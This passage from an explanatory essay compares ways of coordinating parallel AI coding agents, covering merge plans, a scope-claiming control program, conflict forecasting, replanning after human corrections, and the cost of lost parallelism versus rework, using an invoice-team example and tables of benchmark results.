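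For the invoice team, the arrows run from A to B to C. The four agents write different files, so they fit in one batch. A merges before B, and B before C, while D can merge at any point. If D also needed to write to A's customer file, the planner would move D to a second batch.

In the live test, one agent renamed "amount" to "amountCents" and switched it to cents, while a second agent, the consumer, wrote code for the total in its own copy of the files. In some runs the consumer got no information about the change, and in others it got a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. In runs with the plan, it got the exact change to the contract before it started and an instruction to write for the new version. A run succeeded if the two agents' work merged without a conflict and the result passed a check.

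| Model | No coordination | Vague warning | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The result for Opus is far too clear to be due to chance, but it doesn't show why the plan worked. Compared with the warning, the plan came earlier, described the change in full, assigned scopes and set a merge order. Muku didn't test a detailed message that arrives late. In STALE, the benchmark by Xia and colleagues, a full description rescued 82 per cent of runs even though there were no assigned scopes or planned merge order, so the detail probably accounts for much of the difference between the plan and the warning.

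The agents kept to their assignments. In all five runs where two jobs needed the same file, Opus put its new work in a separate file and left the other agent's file alone. This is encouraging, though the scopes in that test were simple.

### Asking before writing

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system that enforces scopes during the work. Before writing, each agent declares which version of the project it starts from, what it relies on and what it intends to change. The agent marks each change as *committed* or *contingent*. A committed change immediately reserves the right to write, while a contingent change, which the agent might need, reserves nothing yet.

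A control program compares the declarations. If two committed changes overlap, the agents normally work one after the other, but they can share a file if they declare separate parts of it. When an agent first tries to make a contingent change, the program checks it against all agents' current claims and either adds it to the agent's scope or refuses it. The program blocks any change the agent didn't declare.

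The design also covers A's switch to cents. If B has declared that it relies on "amount", a change to that field makes B stale, and then C becomes stale too. Both stay stale until they amend their declarations and the program readmits them. Nikolaev's experiments didn't test this part with a human correction.

The first experiment used six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, with one run per arrangement. *Claim Plane: Reliability Gains and the Limits of Selective Concurrency for Parallel Coding Agents* (Nikolaev, 2026) then used 30 pairs, with three runs of each. A pair passed if both features worked and the combined program passed its tests.

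| Arrangement | First test: passed, of 6 | Second test: passed, of 90 | Second test: agents took turns, of 90 | Estimated time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, no control | 2 | 21 | 0 | 134 |
| All declared scope reserved at the start | 6 | 45 | 87 | 188 |
| Scope widened during the work | 3 | 20 | 36 | 172 |
| Always taking turns | 4 | 45 | 90 | 181 |

In the first test, which had six passes, the control program had made the agents take turns in all six pairs. That is nearly the same as the last arrangement, which passed four, so the difference is probably chance. The two arrangements did equally well in the second test. Both experiments also helped the agents by showing them which parts of the code the known solutions had changed. The times are estimates because Nikolaev ran the model calls one at a time.

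Reserving all the declared scope therefore worked by giving up almost all the parallelism, including in 42 of the 45 runs on pairs that CooperBench labels conflict-free. Letting agents widen their scope kept more of them working in parallel, but the program blocked 46 of the 90 runs when an agent tried to make an undeclared change. In 45 of these, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it, and could not amend its declaration and continue.

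A human correction would often cause the same problem, since it can require a change that A had no reason to declare. If the system blocks A from making that change, it prevents the human from correcting the old plan.

### When the correction changes the plan

A plan depends on accurate scopes. Muku wrote them by hand and leaves both automatic scopes and replanning to future work. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, tested how well a program can predict whether two agents' *pull requests* (proposed sets of changes) will touch the same file. Using information available when the requests were opened, a language model ranked a pair that later overlapped above one that didn't about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the other available information raised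 the figure only to 74 per cent.

Even accurate lists of files don't rule out merge conflicts. In a sample that deliberately included many pairs from different agent products, 79 of 167 conflicts were between pull requests that changed none of the same files. The paired pull requests had usually started from different versions of the project, so merging them also brought in changes made between those versions. Claim Plane reduces this risk by tying each declaration to an exact starting version.

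A correction can make accurate scopes wrong. If the human decides that customers should see their balance after they log in, D needs the invoice amounts, and the planner has to draw a new arrow to D. If A has to move the customer addresses into D's account file, two scopes that used to be separate now overlap.

The switch from dollars to cents is harder to handle because it doesn't change the plan. A and B still write the same files as before, and B still depends on A, so rerunning the planner would produce the same batches and merge order. A harness that compared only the two plans would miss the change, so it also has to compare the contracts and send B the new one. If A and B have already merged their dollar versions, the planner needs two new jobs, one to switch A's code to cents and one to adapt B's.

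*RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that revising the plan is worthwhile. In this system, agents record any requirement they discover during the work. The system then revises the division into tasks and reruns only the affected tasks and those that depend on them. The score is the share of requirements met, with extra weight for those the request didn't state. The full system scored 44.7. A version that could update its list of requirements but not its tasks or agents scored 30.3, which was lower than a single agent's 38.3. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and involved no human corrections.

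Plans often need revising even without a human correction. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports that on most of its benchmarks, more than half the tasks needed replanning at least once.

### Lost parallelism and avoided rework

Subramanian and colleagues also measured how much delay results from holding back pull requests that might touch the same file. They replayed the histories of 97 projects under different rules for doing this. The figures are medians.

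| Rule | Overlaps removed | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|
| One pull request at a time | 100% | 167.3% |
| Delay based on perfect knowledge of scopes | 100% | 33.4% |
| Delay based on a forecast | 91.7% | 65.0% |

Good information about scopes therefore avoids most of the delay. The simulation assumes that a delay would not have changed what work the agents did or how long it took, and it counts shared files rather than broken programs. Only about 7 per cent of simultaneous pull requests shared a file, and a third of those shared only documentation, settings or similar files. A and B also share no file, so only the first rule would have kept them apart.

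Nikolaev's second test allows a rough comparison of delay and rework. Suppose a team reruns every failed pair until it passes, each run has the same chance of success, and a run takes 134 seconds in parallel or 181 seconds when agents take turns, whether or not the pair conflicts. On pairs labelled as conflicting, parallel agents passed 6.7 per cent of runs, so they need 134 / 0.067, or about 2,000 seconds, per success. Agents that took turns passed 60 per cent, so they need 181 / 0.6, or about 300 seconds. On the other pairs, both passed 40 per cent, so parallel agents need about 335 seconds and agents that take turns need about 450. Working in parallel is therefore faster overall only when fewer than about 6 per cent of pairs conflict. The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure, but nobody noticed the one that led C to send the bill for $1,999.00 until after it was sent.

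A team can also avoid the choice between waiting and rework by giving closely connected jobs to the same agent. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, look for the division of work with the lowest value of

*W* + α*C*,

where *W* is the time for the longest chain of work that has to happen in order, *C* measures the dependencies between different agents, and α sets how much those dependencies count. Their system groups files that share many names, but gives widely used files agents of their own, so that the rest of a group's work doesn't delay them. On the harder of two benchmarks, it passed 34.1 per cent of the tests, compared with 20.1 for a single agent and 23.3 for a team with one agent per file. It was also 2.1 times as fast as the single agent. If nearly every file depends on every other, the system puts them all in one group and the speed advantage disappears.

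Suppose A's job takes 10 minutes, B's 8, C's 6 and D's 12. If B and C have to wait for finished code, the billing work takes 24 minutes whether one agent does it or three. If they build on promises instead, all four agents can finish in 12 minutes. A single billing agent would then be better only if corrections and misunderstandings in a typical run delayed three agents by at least 12 minutes more than they delayed one.

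A real team may gain less than the 12 minutes. Lyu and colleagues let agents build whole programs with and without parallel subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents shortened runs by about a quarter on one benchmark, but on the other, runs took 40 minutes with subagents and 39 without. The gains were larger on the second benchmark's hard tasks. The sequential hand-offs that Mediratta and colleagues tested, in which agents wait for finished code, become impractical with many agents.

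The invoice team has only three billing jobs, all short, so it could reasonably give them to one agent and the login page to another. The human's correction about cents would then reach the agent that writes the data, the totals and the emails. That agent could still forget to update one of them, but all three would be in its own files, where it could search for every use of "amount".
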